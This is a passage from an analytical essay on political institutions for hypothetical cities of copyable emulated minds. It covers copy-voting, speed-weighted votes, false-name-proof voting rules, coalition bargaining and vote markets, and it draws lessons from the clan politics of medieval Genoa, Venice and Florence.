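| Human | 1,000 | 1 day |
| A thousandth of human | 1 million | 86 seconds |
| A millionth of human | 1 billion | Under a tenth of a second |

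A clan could win a vote by making copies that vote as it has already decided, then ending them that evening. Suppose a city has a thousand clans of a million workers each, and the clan called John wants something all the others oppose. John has a million votes against 999 million, so it needs about 998 million more. It can run the extra voters at a thousandth of human speed, which gives each one 86 seconds of experience in a day, enough time to cast a vote. If workers run at a thousand times human speed, the extra voters cost as much to run for the day as 998 workers, or about a thousandth of what John spends on its own members.

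The other clans would soon do the same. If each spent 1 per cent of the day's budget on extra voters, ten trillion copies would vote, ten thousand for every worker, and the side that spent more would win. The city could not simply treat this as fraud, because every extra voter would be a person with as full a set of memories as any other citizen. Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that ordinary democratic principles would entitle a vast majority of copied minds to political control, including control over welfare payments and property law.

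In the Less Wrong thread *Ideas wanted*, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute asked how democracy might cope with copying. One reader suggested making new copies wait to vote, as children do. The wait would have to be measured in the time each copy experiences, because running a slow copy for a calendar month can cost almost nothing. Eighteen years of experience cost the same at any speed, about as much as a typical worker's hardware for six and a half days. At that price, John's 998 million extra voters would use up the clan's whole budget for 18 calendar years, far longer than Hanson thinks the era might last.

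A waiting period would stop clans from making copies just for polling day, but they could still gain votes by using long-lived workers where they now use spurs, since those workers would qualify while doing their jobs. The city would then be rewarding clans with votes for giving up the cheapest form of labour. Waiting is also meant to let copies grow apart from their originals, but another reader replied that clans would favour minds that didn't. The city could require a certain amount of difference, but a government that decides how a copy must differ from its original, so that it will vote differently, is close to choosing the policy itself.

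### One vote, shared among copies

Shulman and Bostrom argue that if humans could duplicate themselves exactly, they would probably change their constitutions to stop elections from going to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". They give the example of making creators share their voting power with their copies. If an emulation with one vote made three copies, each of the four would have a quarter of a vote. A reader of *Ideas wanted* noted that total voting power then stays constant, and that if copies start with their original's opinions, the balance between parties shifts only when somebody changes their mind.

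Spurs complicate the rule. If an emulation splits its vote with a new spur every morning, and the spur's half disappears with it every evening, the emulation has less than a thousandth of a vote left after ten days. To prevent this, the spur's share must go back to its creator, which is easy enough to arrange since Hanson expects emulations to keep reliable records of who copied whom.

Deciding who should hold the votes at the start is harder. If every living human has one, then John has one vote for all his copies, and billions of humans who were never copied hold nearly all the power in an economy that hardly needs them. Humans might like that result, but it would be hard to sustain. One contributor to the thread describes an election as a peaceful estimate of how many fighters each party could raise in a civil war, which gives the weaker side a reason to accept defeat. An election that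 gave the clans a few thousand votes out of billions would not show which side was stronger.

A city could give one vote to each clan instead. A clan with ten members would have the same vote as one with a billion, so large clans would have a reason to present themselves as several. A clan called John could slightly alter the minds of half its members and declare them a new clan called Jon. Records of copying would prove that Jon descends from John, but wouldn't settle how different a descendant must be to count separately. Hanson leaves open whether identity fades gradually or in steps as copies change.

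In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, a society must either modify "one person, one vote" or regulate the making of minds. They also suggest limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies, so that nobody gains by making them. They think such limits are compatible with giving copies the same moral status as other minds of the same kind, because equal status doesn't always require equal treatment.

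Limits on copying might suit a human society with a few artificial members, but an emulation city depends on copying its workers, and a limit strict enough to protect elections would also limit its labour force. A reader of *Ideas wanted* predicted that one vote per copy would lead to either a huge majority of copies without votes or an illegal underworld of copies that the government brutally represses.

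### Weighing votes by speed

Speed-weighted voting, which Hanson thinks feasible, allows unlimited copying but makes it useless for winning elections. A citizen running at a thousand times human speed gets a thousand times the vote of one running at human speed. If a clan replaces one such fast worker with a million copies running at a thousandth of human speed, each copy has a millionth of the worker's vote, and the clan's total stays the same.

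Another argument for weighting votes by speed, besides preventing cheating, is that a four-year term lasts forty years for an emulation running at ten times human speed, as a contributor to the thread remarked. Weighted voting is also familiar. Plurality, a book on technology and democracy, mentions companies that give one vote per share and federal bodies such as the European Union that weight votes by population.

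The cost of running a mind is proportional to its speed, so a dollar buys the same number of votes whether it runs one fast citizen or a million slow ones. To outvote everyone else, John would have to increase its spending on its members by 998 times, and keep spending for as long as the city measured speeds. That protects the city against a single ambitious clan of ordinary wealth, but it also makes votes nearly proportional to spending, which one reader in the thread summed up as "more power to rich people".

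It still differs a little from selling votes, because only money spent on living counts. Suppose two clans each earn 100 units, and one spends 90 on running its members while the other spends 60 and invests the rest. The first has 50% more votes, although the second is getting richer. A clan would therefore lose influence by saving. A firm could also increase its managers' votes by running them faster than their work required.

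Hanson adds that this system requires intrusive monitoring. If the city checked speeds only at noon on polling day, clans would slow their members all morning and speed them up at noon. The city therefore has to meter every mind to measure how much subjective time each citizen has lived since the last election. External tests wouldn't be enough, because a fast emulation could answer quick questions on behalf of five slow ones, and a busy processor might be running an accounting program rather than a mind.

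Citizens would have good reason to refuse a meter with access to their hardware. Hanson expects most emulations to fear mind theft, since a thief who copies a worker can enslave the copy, torture it or learn its secrets. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital mind that could inspect everything, report only whether it found a crime, and then discard its memories of the visit. Such an inspector could confirm a clan's declared running time in the same way. The clan would still have to trust that nobody had copied the inspector before it forgot.

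The city could avoid inspecting what the hardware runs by weighting votes by hardware rent, which its auctions already record. The weights would then include hardware that runs no mind, and the remaining difference between this system and voting by spending would disappear.

### Counting rules that ignore extra votes

Some auction rules make false-name bids pointless, and a voting rule might do the same for extra votes. Computer scientists call a rule *false-name-proof* if nobody ever gains by voting more than once. They also want *participation*, meaning that nobody ever gains by not voting. Ordinary majority rule satisfies participation but is not false-name-proof, since a second vote can break a tie.

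Let $P(x,y)$ be the chance that a proposal passes with $x$ votes for it and $y$ against. Participation means that one more supporter can't lower this chance. False-name-proofness means that a supporter who has already voted can't raise it by voting again. So once a proposal has at least one vote in favour, further votes in favour don't affect its chance of passing, and the same goes for votes against. A proposal with a hundred votes for and one against must therefore have the same chance as one with a single vote on each side, so $P(100,1) = P(1,1)$, and a rule that treats both sides alike must set that chance at one half.

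*Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* (Conitzer 2007) works out every rule of this kind for any number of options. Each rule chooses an option at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise it draws two options at random, picks the one that all voters prefer if they agree, and flips a coin if they don't. In a city of a billion, somebody would almost always disagree, so the votes would almost never affect the outcome.

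*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (2025) proves that no rule that always names a definite winner can satisfy both conditions and treat all options alike, if voters may rank the options in any order. It also proves that a rule satisfying both conditions must ignore who cast each vote, so a city couldn't solve the problem by giving trusted citizens heavier votes. It could instead stop treating the options alike and keep every existing law unless all voters want to change it. Extra votes would then be useless, but any citizen could block any reform.

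These results assume that extra votes are free. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, suppose that each one costs $c$, as a fraction of what winning is worth to the voter. The best rule for two options then gives the leading side a chance of

$$\min\{1,\ \tfrac{1}{2} + c\,(x-y)\}$$

whenever both sides have some votes. An extra vote raises the chance of winning by at most $c$, which is no more than it costs. If $c$ is 0.15, a vote of five to four gives the larger side a 65 per cent chance, and five to one gives it certainty. In a big electorate the lead is usually large, so the chance that the majority gets its way approaches 100 per cent as the number of voters grows.

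That sounds promising even for emulations. If winning is worth 1,000 dollars to each citizen and a polling-day copy costs a tenth of a cent, $c$ is a millionth, and a lead of 500,000 votes is enough for certainty. Most elections in a city of a billion would have a larger lead.

The rule fails when supporters of the same option split the cost of an extra vote, which benefits them all. Wagman and Conitzer found the best rule that withstands such sharing, but it adds only $c/k$ to the leader's chance of winning when the leader goes from $k$ votes to $k+1$. With $c$ at 0.15, a leader with five votes to one now has an 81 per cent chance. In a very large electorate where each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring a given option, and $c$ is 0.1, the rule goes against the majority at least 40 per cent of the time. With $c$ at a millionth and a two-to-one split, the majority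 wins 50.00007 per cent of the time. Emulation clans make this weaker rule necessary because their members pool money and trust one another completely.

### Why a clan would vote as one

Even without cheating, members of a clan would probably vote alike, because they start with the same opinions and share legal liability and often a treasury. They can also share the work of being informed. In a human city, a voter has little reason to spend weeks studying a budget, because one vote rarely changes anything. A clan of a million can assign one copy to study the budget for a subjective year, equivalent to about half a minute of running time per member. The others can trust the report more than they would a newspaper, since each of them would probably have reached much the same conclusions.

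Some loyalties unite members of different clans. Hanson expects emulations to feel so secure in their clan identity that they put most of their personal energy into their jobs, teams and associates. The Johns who maintain cooling pipes may want higher pay for pipe engineers, while the Johns who pay for cooling may not. A clan would have to settle such disputes before it could bargain with anyone else.

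Hanson argues that the emulation world selects for personalities that are good at governing copies of themselves. A clan grows when its members do well in business, and quarrels between members waste money. Suppose two clans each earn 10 per cent more than their running costs, but internal disputes use up 5 per cent of running costs in one clan and 1 per cent in the other. The second clan has almost twice as much left to invest in new copies. When margins are this thin, small differences in self-government have a large effect on growth, and Hanson's thousand leading clans would be the ones that survived this competition.

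A clan's internal politics would look odd to us, because an election among copies of the same person would have nearly identical candidates and voters. Divisions would come from differences in circumstances, such as those between managers who run fast and retirees who run slowly. Hanson thinks clans would bond better if their members avoided meeting directly. A clan might also commit to following a decision market, which would spare members from choosing sides.

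Selection for self-government doesn't produce clans that are good at governing others. A personality that keeps peace among its own copies might be greedy or suspicious towards other clans, and could still prosper if it won more than its share of the city's revenue. Unity would help it do so, because a united clan can promise an ally a million votes and deliver them. Hanson also expects clan nepotism to be a worse problem than family nepotism is now. A clan member who runs a ministry can staff it with copies he knows as well as he knows himself.

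### Dividing 100 units among three clans

Suppose clans A, B and C have equal votes and must divide 100 units of city revenue by majority. A and B agree on (50, 50, 0), which gives them 50 each and C nothing. C then offers A a better deal, (60, 0, 40), and both vote for it. B, now left out, offers C (0, 45, 55), which both prefer. A now has nothing, so it proposes (50, 50, 0) again, and B accepts because it gets 50 instead of 45.

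No other division would have ended the argument, because some clan must be getting a positive amount, and the other two can always take it and share it. The Marquis de Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that majorities can cycle like this. Kenneth Arrow later proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. *Plurality* summarises his theorem as showing that no system with such simple ballots can, in general, reasonably represent the common will.

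If the council allows only two votes, whoever sets their order decides the outcome. Suppose everyone votes for whichever division gives them more. If the council first compares (50, 50, 0) with (60, 0, 40), the winner then loses to (0, 45, 55). If it first compares (60, 0, 40) with (0, 45, 55), the winner then loses to (50, 50, 0). If it first compares (50, 50, 0) with (0, 45, 55), the winner then loses to (60, 0, 40).

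This can happen even when the clans are unequal. If A and B each have 49 per cent of the votes and C has 2 per cent, any two of them still make a majority, so C bargains as strongly as the others. Speed weighting would therefore not guarantee rich clans influence in proportion to their spending. If C spent heavily to raise its share to 30 per cent, leaving A and B with 35 each, it would gain no bargaining power.

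In 1989 the political scientists David Baron and John Ferejohn analysed a legislature with stricter procedure. It draws one member at random to propose a division, which the others can only accept or reject. If a majority rejects it, the legislature draws again. Before any draw, each of three equal clans can expect a third of the money, so a clan will accept 33 units now if it loses nothing by waiting. The proposer gives 33 units to one clan, gives nothing to the other and keeps 67. The proposal passes at once, which ends the circling. With a thousand equal clans and 100,000 units, the proposer gives 100 units to each of 500 allies, keeps 50,000 and leaves 499 clans with nothing.

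Without the strict procedure, coalitions among the same thousand clans would be very unstable. A coalition of 501 could take everything, about 200 units each. The 499 clans left out would need only two defectors. They could offer those two 300 units each and still keep about 199 each instead of nothing. So a city can either let anyone propose a deal at any time and see its coalitions break up, or limit who may propose and make that right very valuable.

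### Lobbying and constant change

Hanson expects shifting coalitions to be costly, both in lobbying and in change. In a standard model of lobbying, each clan's chance of winning a prize equals its share of the total spent. Three equal clans competing for 100 units would spend about 22 each, or 67 in total, while a thousand equal clans would spend 99.9 in total. Bribes only move money from one clan to another, but persuasion by emulations uses hardware that could be doing something else. Copying makes this worse, since every clan can send as many copies of its best lobbyist as it can afford.

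Changing governments would be costly partly because emulations think much faster than they can build. A government that lasted four subjective years would be in office for only a day and a half of ordinary time. Few cooling mains could be proposed and finished in that time, so each new coalition would inherit half-finished works that its members never wanted. In a city that doubles every month, delaying a main by a few days could cost more than building it.

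Clans would foresee these losses and might agree to stop fighting. Suppose the three clans accept equal shares of 33 units in every term. A and B could break the agreement and take 50 each, a gain of about 17 for one term. If the clans then went back to changing coalitions every term, and each change wasted 10 units, they would average 30 units each. A and B would get about 3 units a term less than under the agreement, which would cancel their gain after five terms, or about a week. Clans that expect to last for months have a strong reason to keep the agreement, so Hanson's forecast of constant change doesn't follow from the arithmetic of majorities alone.

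Disputes over budget shares seem more likely when hundreds of clans grow at different rates. A clan that has doubled its membership will argue that equal shares are out of date, while one that has shrunk will reply that everyone agreed to them. Every revision of the shares reopens the division of the whole budget.

### Measures against coalitions

Several of the new practices that Hanson thinks emulations might adopt could help limit coalition politics, but each would leave clans something else to fight over.

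**Random juries.** In an interview published by SayIt (2018), the cryptographer David Chaum describes a system that picks voters at random, as if every citizen flipped 20 coins and could vote only if all 20 came up heads. Each citizen would have about a one in a million chance of voting, so a city of a billion would have roughly 950 voters. Chaum says he and his colleagues proved that nobody, including themselves, can manipulate the selection, and that it stays secret until after the result.

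Voters drawn at random and kept secret are hard to find and bribe, and each has more reason to study the question. But a draw from all citizens rewards copying, since a clan that doubles its numbers doubles its expected voters. The city would do better to draw clans first and then one member from each. That also weakens narrow majorities. In an ordinary vote, 501 clans out of a thousand always win. On a jury of 101 clans drawn at random, they win about 51 per cent of the time, or about 49 per cent if two of them defect. The clans left out would then gain less than 2,000 units on average by winning over two defectors, instead of the whole 100,000, so they would have much less reason to break up a coalition.

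A coalition of 600 clans would still win about 98 per cent of the time on such a jury. Clans would therefore try to build broad coalitions, which have to share the gains among more members. A jury of 11 would hold the same coalition to about 75 per cent, but government would be more erratic. Clans would then compete to choose the questions, because a jury can only answer what it is asked. They would also fight over the official list of clans, where John and Jon would want separate entries.

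A milder version, proposed in *Representative Randomness*, keeps ordinary elections but has the authorities give extra weight to randomly chosen votes after everyone has voted. Because neither voters nor campaigns would know in advance whose votes will count for more, campaigns would have less reason to concentrate on particular voters. It would do nothing about clans, because the random weights average out over a million members. If one vote in ten counted tenfold, a clan's total would typically vary by about a seventh of 1 per cent. To affect clans, the city would have to draw a single weight for each one.

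In *Trade quarks, not votes*, Hanson (2015) considers increasingly radical freedoms for voters. A citizen might save an unused vote for a later election, move it from the race for mayor to the race for president, exchange it with someone else or sell it for cash. Saving and moving votes would help a minority that cares strongly about one issue against a majority that hardly cares. A clan of cooling engineers, for example, could give up its say on virtual parks for more say on pipes. That would reduce lobbying, because the clan could get its way on pipes without trading favours with everyone interested in parks.

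Selling votes for cash is more dangerous. Suppose a thousand clans have one vote each and would otherwise share 100,000 units equally. One clan offers the others 1 unit per vote. Any clan whose vote won't decide the outcome gains a unit by selling. If every clan reasons like this, the buyer gets the 500 votes it needs for 500 units and takes the whole 100,000. A rival buyer could bid the price up to about 200 units a vote. The sellers would then do well, but the 499 clans that sold nothing would still lose their whole share.

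Permanent vote sales would end the shifting of coalitions, because a buyer who owned most of the votes would need no allies. Power would go to whoever could raise the money first. That buyer would have some reason to govern well, as the owner of a firm does, but the rest of the city would be ruled by one owner instead of by unstable coalitions. The city would also have to fix the number of votes, or clans could make new copies and sell the copies' votes.

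If a city sells citizenship and the vote comes with it, a clan must pay for each voter it adds. Suppose citizenship costs as much as running a typical worker for one calendar day. John's 998 million extra voters would then cost the clan its whole budget for 998 days. Anybody who disliked the government could sell their citizenship and leave, and the rulers could tell from a falling price that people thought less of the city.

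The same fee would exclude many ordinary workers. A calendar day is 2.7 years to the typical emulation, and one that earned 10 per cent more than its running costs would have to save for 27 of its own years to pay the fee. Clans would buy most of the citizenships from their treasuries and expect a say in how the holders voted. A ruling coalition could also create more citizens. If 501 of a thousand citizens sold 500 new citizenships cheaply to their friends, the opposition would fall from 49.9 to 33.3 per cent without anyone changing sides. Factions would then fight over the price and number of new citizenships, so a founding charter would need to fix both.

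If a city uses binding decision markets to adopt only policies that raise forecast profit, it has no reason to prefer a split of (50, 50, 0) among three clans to one of (0, 45, 55), because both add up to 100. If a proposal had to beat the existing arrangement by a margin, neither split could replace the other. This removes pure transfers from politics, which is a large gain if coalitions are fighting over transfers.

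Many policies combine a transfer with a small benefit. Suppose one route for a cooling main raises city profit by 10 units and another raises it by 9, but the first also moves 50 units of rent from clan B's tenants to clan A's. The market would choose the first. A would therefore look for slightly useful projects that enrich it, and B would do the same. Clans would also fight over the outcome measure and the list of proposals, as the earlier sections describe. Even if the city maximised its profit, it would still have to decide who receives it.

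When officials allocate space and cooling, clans compete for their favour. An auction instead gives the sites to the highest bidder. The value that clans used to receive as favours then reaches the city as cash, which is much easier to divide in a council vote. An auction without a rule for its revenue could therefore make political competition among clans worse.

A growing city would probably have money left over after paying for utilities and repaying investors. If it paid every citizen equally, clans would make copies to collect more payments, and if it paid in proportion to hardware, the richest clans would get the most. It could avoid both problems by paying dividends on a fixed number of shares that the founders issued at the start, since a clan couldn't gain shares by copying itself. Clans would then bargain hardest over who received the first shares and over any charter clause that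 let a later majority issue more.

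## How medieval Italian city-republics held rival clans in balance, or failed to

Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans in his emulation cities. But he has also written that most ancient societies usually had a single dominant power coalition, that most democratic cities still do, and that larger democracies have often settled into two factions of roughly equal strength. An emulation city would have more inhabitants than any nation, so it is hard to know which pattern to expect.

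The medieval city-republics of northern Italy are useful cases for studying how cities balance rival clans. Rich families there traded together, armed themselves against one another and shared out the public offices, usually with no king close enough to settle their quarrels. Genoa, Venice and Florence are too few to generalize from, but their histories differ sharply, and economists and historians have worked out some of the reasons.

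### Genoa's hired ruler

Shortly after 1096 the Genoese formed a commune, a sworn association led by elected consuls. Two clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, had the money and armed men that any large expedition needed. In *Building a State*, the economic historian Avner Greif argues that they didn't fight over the city because each clan kept enough armed supporters to make an attack by the other unprofitable.

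Mutual deterrence kept the peace between Genoa's two rival clans from 1099 to 1154, but it held back trade. Merchants prospered through privileges in foreign ports, such as lower customs duties, and Genoa could win these on a large scale only when both clans contributed. Each new privilege also made control of the city more valuable, so each clan had to spend more on deterring the other. If privileges in a new port brought each clan 10 a year, but each then had to spend another 12 a year on armed supporters to stay safe, neither would want them.

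By 1154 Pisa had won privileges from Byzantium to Spain, far more than Genoa had, though its population was at most 60 per cent of Genoa's. One clan, the Visconti, held 65 per cent of Pisa's known leadership posts until 1153, so it could enrich the city without strengthening a rival. Pisa fits Hanson's pattern, and its dominant clan served the city's merchants better than the balance between Genoa's clans served theirs.

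In 1154 the German emperor Frederick Barbarossa crossed the Alps to reimpose his authority on the Italian cities. Greif argues that an outside threat makes seizing a city less attractive, because the winner would have to face the enemy alone. Members of Genoa's two rival clans served together as consuls for the first time in 49 years, and by 1162 the city had privileges in all the main trading centres of the Mediterranean. In 1164 the emperor failed to appear for a joint campaign and the threat seemed to have passed. The clans then went to war for control of a city that had become much more valuable.

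The fighting ended in 1194, when another emperor demanded Genoese ships for an attack on Sicily. The Carmadinos refused to take part unless the government changed, and the emperor's agent proposed a *podestà*, an outsider who would govern the city as its military leader, judge and administrator. The first one died during the campaign. The Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor and kept hiring podestàs, usually for a year at a time.

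A podestà strong enough to crush either clan could have taken the city for himself, and no podestà ever tried. But it is not obvious how a podestà weaker than each clan could stop one from attacking the other. Greif's solution is a set of incentives that reinforce one another. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose control of Genoa is worth 1,000 to a clan, a peaceful share is worth 400, and fighting costs each participant 50.

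- **Without a podestà.** Two equal clans each have an even chance of winning. An attack is worth 500 minus 50, or 450, which is better than 400, so they fight.
- **The attacker's choice.** If the podestà and the other clan fight side by side, the attacker's chance falls to, say, 30 per cent. An attack is now worth about 250, and peace is better.
- **The podestà's choice.** He earns a wage of 200, but only if no clan has taken over by the end of his term. Defending the victim is worth 70 per cent of 200, minus 50, which is 90. He could sell his help to the attacker instead, but a clan that had won could break its promise, and his only remedy would be to fight it. If he had a 10 per cent chance of winning that fight, and the city was worth 600 to him, the threat would be worth 10. No clan can credibly offer him more than that.
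- **The victim's choice.** The podestà helps only a clan that defends itself. If the victim gives in, it loses everything. If it fights, it can expect 70 per cent of 400, minus 50, which is 230.

Giving the podestà more soldiers can make the arrangement fail. Suppose he would have a 30 per cent chance against a clan on his own, and his help to the defender would cut an attacker's chance to 20 per cent. Loyalty is now worth 110 to him, but the threat he could make after a betrayal is worth 130, so he joins the attacker. The city could keep him loyal by raising his wage, but only until he was strong enough to take the city alone. The clans also have to stay roughly equal. If one grew until it had an even chance against the other clan and the podestà together, attacking would again be worth 450.

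The Genoese rules fit this logic well. A council of district representatives chose the podestà. Neither he nor his relatives to the third degree could socialise with the Genoese, marry them, buy property in the city or do business there. When his term ended, he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct, then leave with his soldiers and keep away for several years. Other cities hired podestàs too, so a good reputation was worth money.

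To explain the peace, some historians argued that the podestà merely administered a city whose clans gained from cooperating, and others that he imposed order by force. Greif replies that the gains from cooperating had not prevented the civil wars, and that a man with enough force to impose peace could have made himself dictator. In the two decades after the reform, Genoa's long-distance trade grew by at least 6 per cent a year, compared with 3 per cent in the three decades before it. Some of that growth may have come from the commercial boom across northern Italy rather than from the new government.

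The podestà had no reason to weaken the clans, because his usefulness depended on the balance between them. The clans went on fortifying their houses, buying supporters and raising their sons to take revenge. Vendetta killings happened even in churches, and clans asked the pope for permission to build churches of their own. Business had also moved indoors during the civil wars. One notary wrote 88 per cent of his overseas contracts in public places between 1155 and 1164, but another wrote 90 per cent of his in private in 1186, and the podestàs never reversed the change.

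In Genoa, families outside the old clans grew rich on trade and armed themselves, and the old clans recruited allies into *alberghi*, artificial clans whose members signed contracts and took a common surname. By 1311 the city was so unstable that it submitted to the German king. After 1339 the podestà, a magistrate hired from outside the city, could no longer keep order, and Genoa went through 39 revolts and civil wars in the next 200 years.

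The Bank of San Giorgio limited what the winners of Genoa's power struggles could take. After Venice defeated Genoa in 1381, the city handed tax revenues to its creditors, who formed the bank. Machiavelli observed that whoever ruled Genoa had to respect the bank because it had arms, money and influence.

Greif dates Genoa's lasting stability to the new aristocratic republic of 1528, and suggests that the city's commercial decline may have helped, presumably because there was less to fight over. The new constitution divided the nobility into 28 alberghi with nominally equal representation. Molinari (2023), in *Much ado about nothing*, simulated its rounds of voting and drawing lots and found the system so biased that it could not have brought concord among the nobles. If both are right, fair representation contributed little to the city's stability.

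### Venice's election by lot and vote

Venice had rich trading families too, and its head of state, the *doge*, served for life. From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the Great Council, an assembly of male oligarchs, chose each doge in ten rounds:

| Round | Result | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 members | Lot, from Council members aged 30 or over |
| 2 | 9 | Lot |
| 3 | 40 | Vote, each needing 7 approvals out of 9 |
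| 4 | 12 | Lot |
| 5 | 25 | Vote, 9 out of 12 |
| 6 | 9 | Lot |
| 7 | 45 | Vote, 7 out of 9 |
| 8 | 11 | Lot |
| 9 | 41 | Vote, 9 out of 11 |
| 10 | The doge | Vote, 25 out of 41 |

When Venice elected its doge, no two members of a family could sit in the same electoral college. Molinari (2020), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, thinks the procedure was probably meant to stop a family or clique from installing its own candidate and gaining permanent control.

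In an ordinary vote of 480 oligarchs, the Council's size in 1268, a coalition of 241 could settle the result in advance. Under the Venetian rules it would first need seven of the nine seats after the second draw. Even a coalition with two-thirds of the Council would win that many only about 38 per cent of the time. In about 62 per cent of draws the remaining third would hold between three and six seats, so neither side could choose the next college without the other. Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculate that a minority is more likely than not to gain this blocking power once it has 138 supporters out of 480. Three more draws followed, and any of them could still upset an agreement made at this stage.

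The two computer scientists also compared the full procedure with shorter versions. Each extra pair of rounds raised the minority's chance of electing its own doge by less than the pair before, and they conclude that the Venetians were sensible to stop at ten rounds.

An earlier version of Molinari's paper (2018) analyses one draw followed by one vote. In this procedure, a minority's chance of winning never exceeds its share of the assembly, and a higher voting threshold brings that chance closer to the share. The draw also makes bribery less rewarding because buying a few more supporters barely changes a faction's chance of winning, which is the same reason random juries weaken narrow majorities.

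Drawing lots could not prevent manoeuvring within the final college of 41 that elected the doge of Venice. In 1423 Francesco Foscari got 17 votes in the ninth ballot and won with 26 in the tenth. His supporters had allegedly voted for a candidate nobody wanted, to entice others to vote for Foscari, and then switched to him all at once. According to Coggins and Perali (1998), in *64% Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, the 25-vote threshold for winning matches a rule that prevents majority cycles under certain conditions.

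Both models of the draws assume two factions whose members never change sides, and both rely on a guess about what happens when neither faction can win a vote, whereas Venetian politics involved about 200 families in the late thirteenth century. The procedure didn't spread the office widely. The 75 doges elected under it shared 44 surnames, and 70 of them came from families that already had seats on the Great Council in 1297, when Venice all but closed it to new families. No single family ruled Venice, but the same class did for five centuries. If Hanson would call that class a dominant coalition, Venice fits his pattern, but the pattern is then so broad that few places could fail to fit it.

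The office was also a modest prize, since laws restricted what a doge could do and he paid state expenses from his own pocket. Venetian families may also have been easier to reconcile. Molinari warns that forcing rivals to negotiate could lead to civil war where clans are strongly hostile, and gives Genoa as the contrasting case. The ten rounds may therefore have helped a fairly cooperative elite stay cooperative without being able to pacify a feuding one.

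### How the Medici took Florence

Florence also used chance to fill its governing council, the Priorate. Seats rotated at random within a select circle and members served for only two months, but one family still took control of the city.

A group of old families, whom historians call the oligarchs, had run Florence since 1382. Padgett and Ansell (1993), in *Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434*, compared them with the supporters of the banker Cosimo de' Medici. Among 215 politically prominent families, they counted 42 on the Medici side and 41 on the oligarchs', with almost the same median wealth (20,874 and 21,053 florins). The Medici side had more recently risen families, which the Florentines called new men, but it also had many old ones.

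The researchers mapped nine kinds of tie among 92 of the families, including marriages, partnerships, loans and friendships. The oligarchs had married into one another's families and done business together for years, while Medici supporters had few ties to each other, and most could reach the rest of the elite only through the Medici. Of the families that depended on the Medici in this way, 93 per cent joined their party.

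The Medici also kept different kinds of followers apart. They married into old families from other parts of the city, with only 14 per cent of their marriages inside their own quarter. They did business with new men close to home, where they had 59 per cent of their economic ties. The old families looked down on the new men and seldom met them, so followers who wanted to rebel would have had no trusted way of organising without the Medici finding out.

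The oligarchs' denser network turned out to be a weakness. In September 1434 their leader, Rinaldo Albizzi, told his supporters to bring their troops to a piazza to seize the government. Only some came, and after talking it over they began to drift away. As Albizzi fetched more men, others left. The Medici party immediately sent its supporters to defend the city hall, although Cosimo was in exile in Venice. Cosimo returned in triumph, and the leading oligarchs went into exile. Padgett and Ansell print 1433 as the year of the showdown but date the takeover to 1434, as do other historians, including Ianziti (2008), in *Leonardo Bruni, the Medici, and the Florentine Histories*.

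Most of this evidence comes from one historian's book about the two parties, so it covers active partisans much better than neutral families. It explains which side a family joined, but not why it took a side at all. Still, the link between dependence and loyalty is very strong, especially since wealth predicts so little.

Padgett and Ansell don't think Cosimo planned any of this. After a workers' revolt in 1378, the victorious families cut off many of the old families that had cooperated with the rebels, and those families then had trouble finding marriage partners nearby. The oligarchs also snubbed the new men. The Medici offered both groups a connection, but didn't see how they could use it until the last years before 1434.

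While in power, Cosimo held the city's highest office for only six months in total and almost never made a public speech. He politely promised petitioners that he would look into their requests, and they then competed to guess what he wanted. Because nobody could point to an order that served his interests, he could be both judge and boss. His regime survived challenges in 1465–6 and 1478 and fell in 1494, according to Reviews in History's *A History of Florence, 1200-1575*. For more than a century, then, Florence mostly had one dominant coalition at a time, as Hanson would expect, though power changed hands violently.

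### What the cities suggest about clans of copies

Cities in this period needed more than a large number of clans to keep them in balance. Genoa's clans stayed in balance while they were about equally strong and a third party stood to gain from keeping them so. Venice kept the balance by making the deciding votes hard to buy in advance and the office of doge less valuable to hold. Florence chose officials at random for short terms, but this didn't stop the Medici from dominating the city, because they could influence who was eligible and their opponents, though tied to one another, had no one who could get them to act together.

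Applying any of this to emulations is an inference, and a shaky one because emulations can be copied exactly. Genoa wanted a ruler with no relatives in the city. If the same thousand clans supply workers to every emulation city, almost any candidate from elsewhere will have millions of copies of himself already living in the city that hires him. The city would have to hire from an obscure clan, or perhaps hire a human, who would think far too slowly for the job.

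The Venetian method would carry over better, with one seat per clan in each college. Venice isolated its voters so that factions couldn't coordinate, but this would work less well with emulations. A bargain between two clans would bind whichever members the lot picked, because every copy made after the bargain would remember it and have much the same reasons to honour it. Drawing lots would still disrupt coalitions of clans, but a clan wouldn't have to worry that the lot had picked one of its less reliable members.

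Copying would also make the military balance between clans less stable. A Genoese clan prepared for war by building towers and recruiting clients, which its rivals could see. An emulation clan with spare hardware could copy one guard into ten thousand in an afternoon. Rivals who feared this would keep their own hardware in reserve and might attack early. Rapid growth would add to the strain. Genoa's trade grew about 46-fold between 1160 and 1314, and a city that doubled every month would grow as much in five and a half months. But its citizens would experience those months as about 450 years, so they would have longer than the Genoese did to fix their institutions.

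Genoa could keep its podestà weak by limiting how many soldiers he had. An emulation city would also have to limit its ruler's speed, because a ruler who lived through a century during a one-year term would have plenty of time to plan a coup. A term of one calendar day would give the typical emulation about 2.7 years in office, which is closer to the length the Genoese intended.

Easy monitoring could help keep the peace. Genoa examined its podestà only after his term, but an emulation city could audit its own continuously, and its auction records would show which clans were buying unusual amounts of power and cooling. Clans that could see one another's preparations would need fewer guards. But one office might see everything while the clans saw only what it chose to tell them. Like the Medici in Florence, it would then be the one party through which all the others had to deal.

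## What makes a single ruler of a city easier or harder

A human ruler needs other people to guard him, inform him and carry out his orders, and any of them can turn on him. Genoa relied on this dependence when it limited its podestà's soldiers. Hanson thinks strong central rulers are more feasible among emulations because a leader could run faster than his subordinates, put spurs of himself in sensitive posts, and use a sealed form of inspection called a *safe* to reassure wary citizens. Speed and spurs would reduce his need for other people, and the safe would help him win the support of those he still needed.

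### A fast ruler

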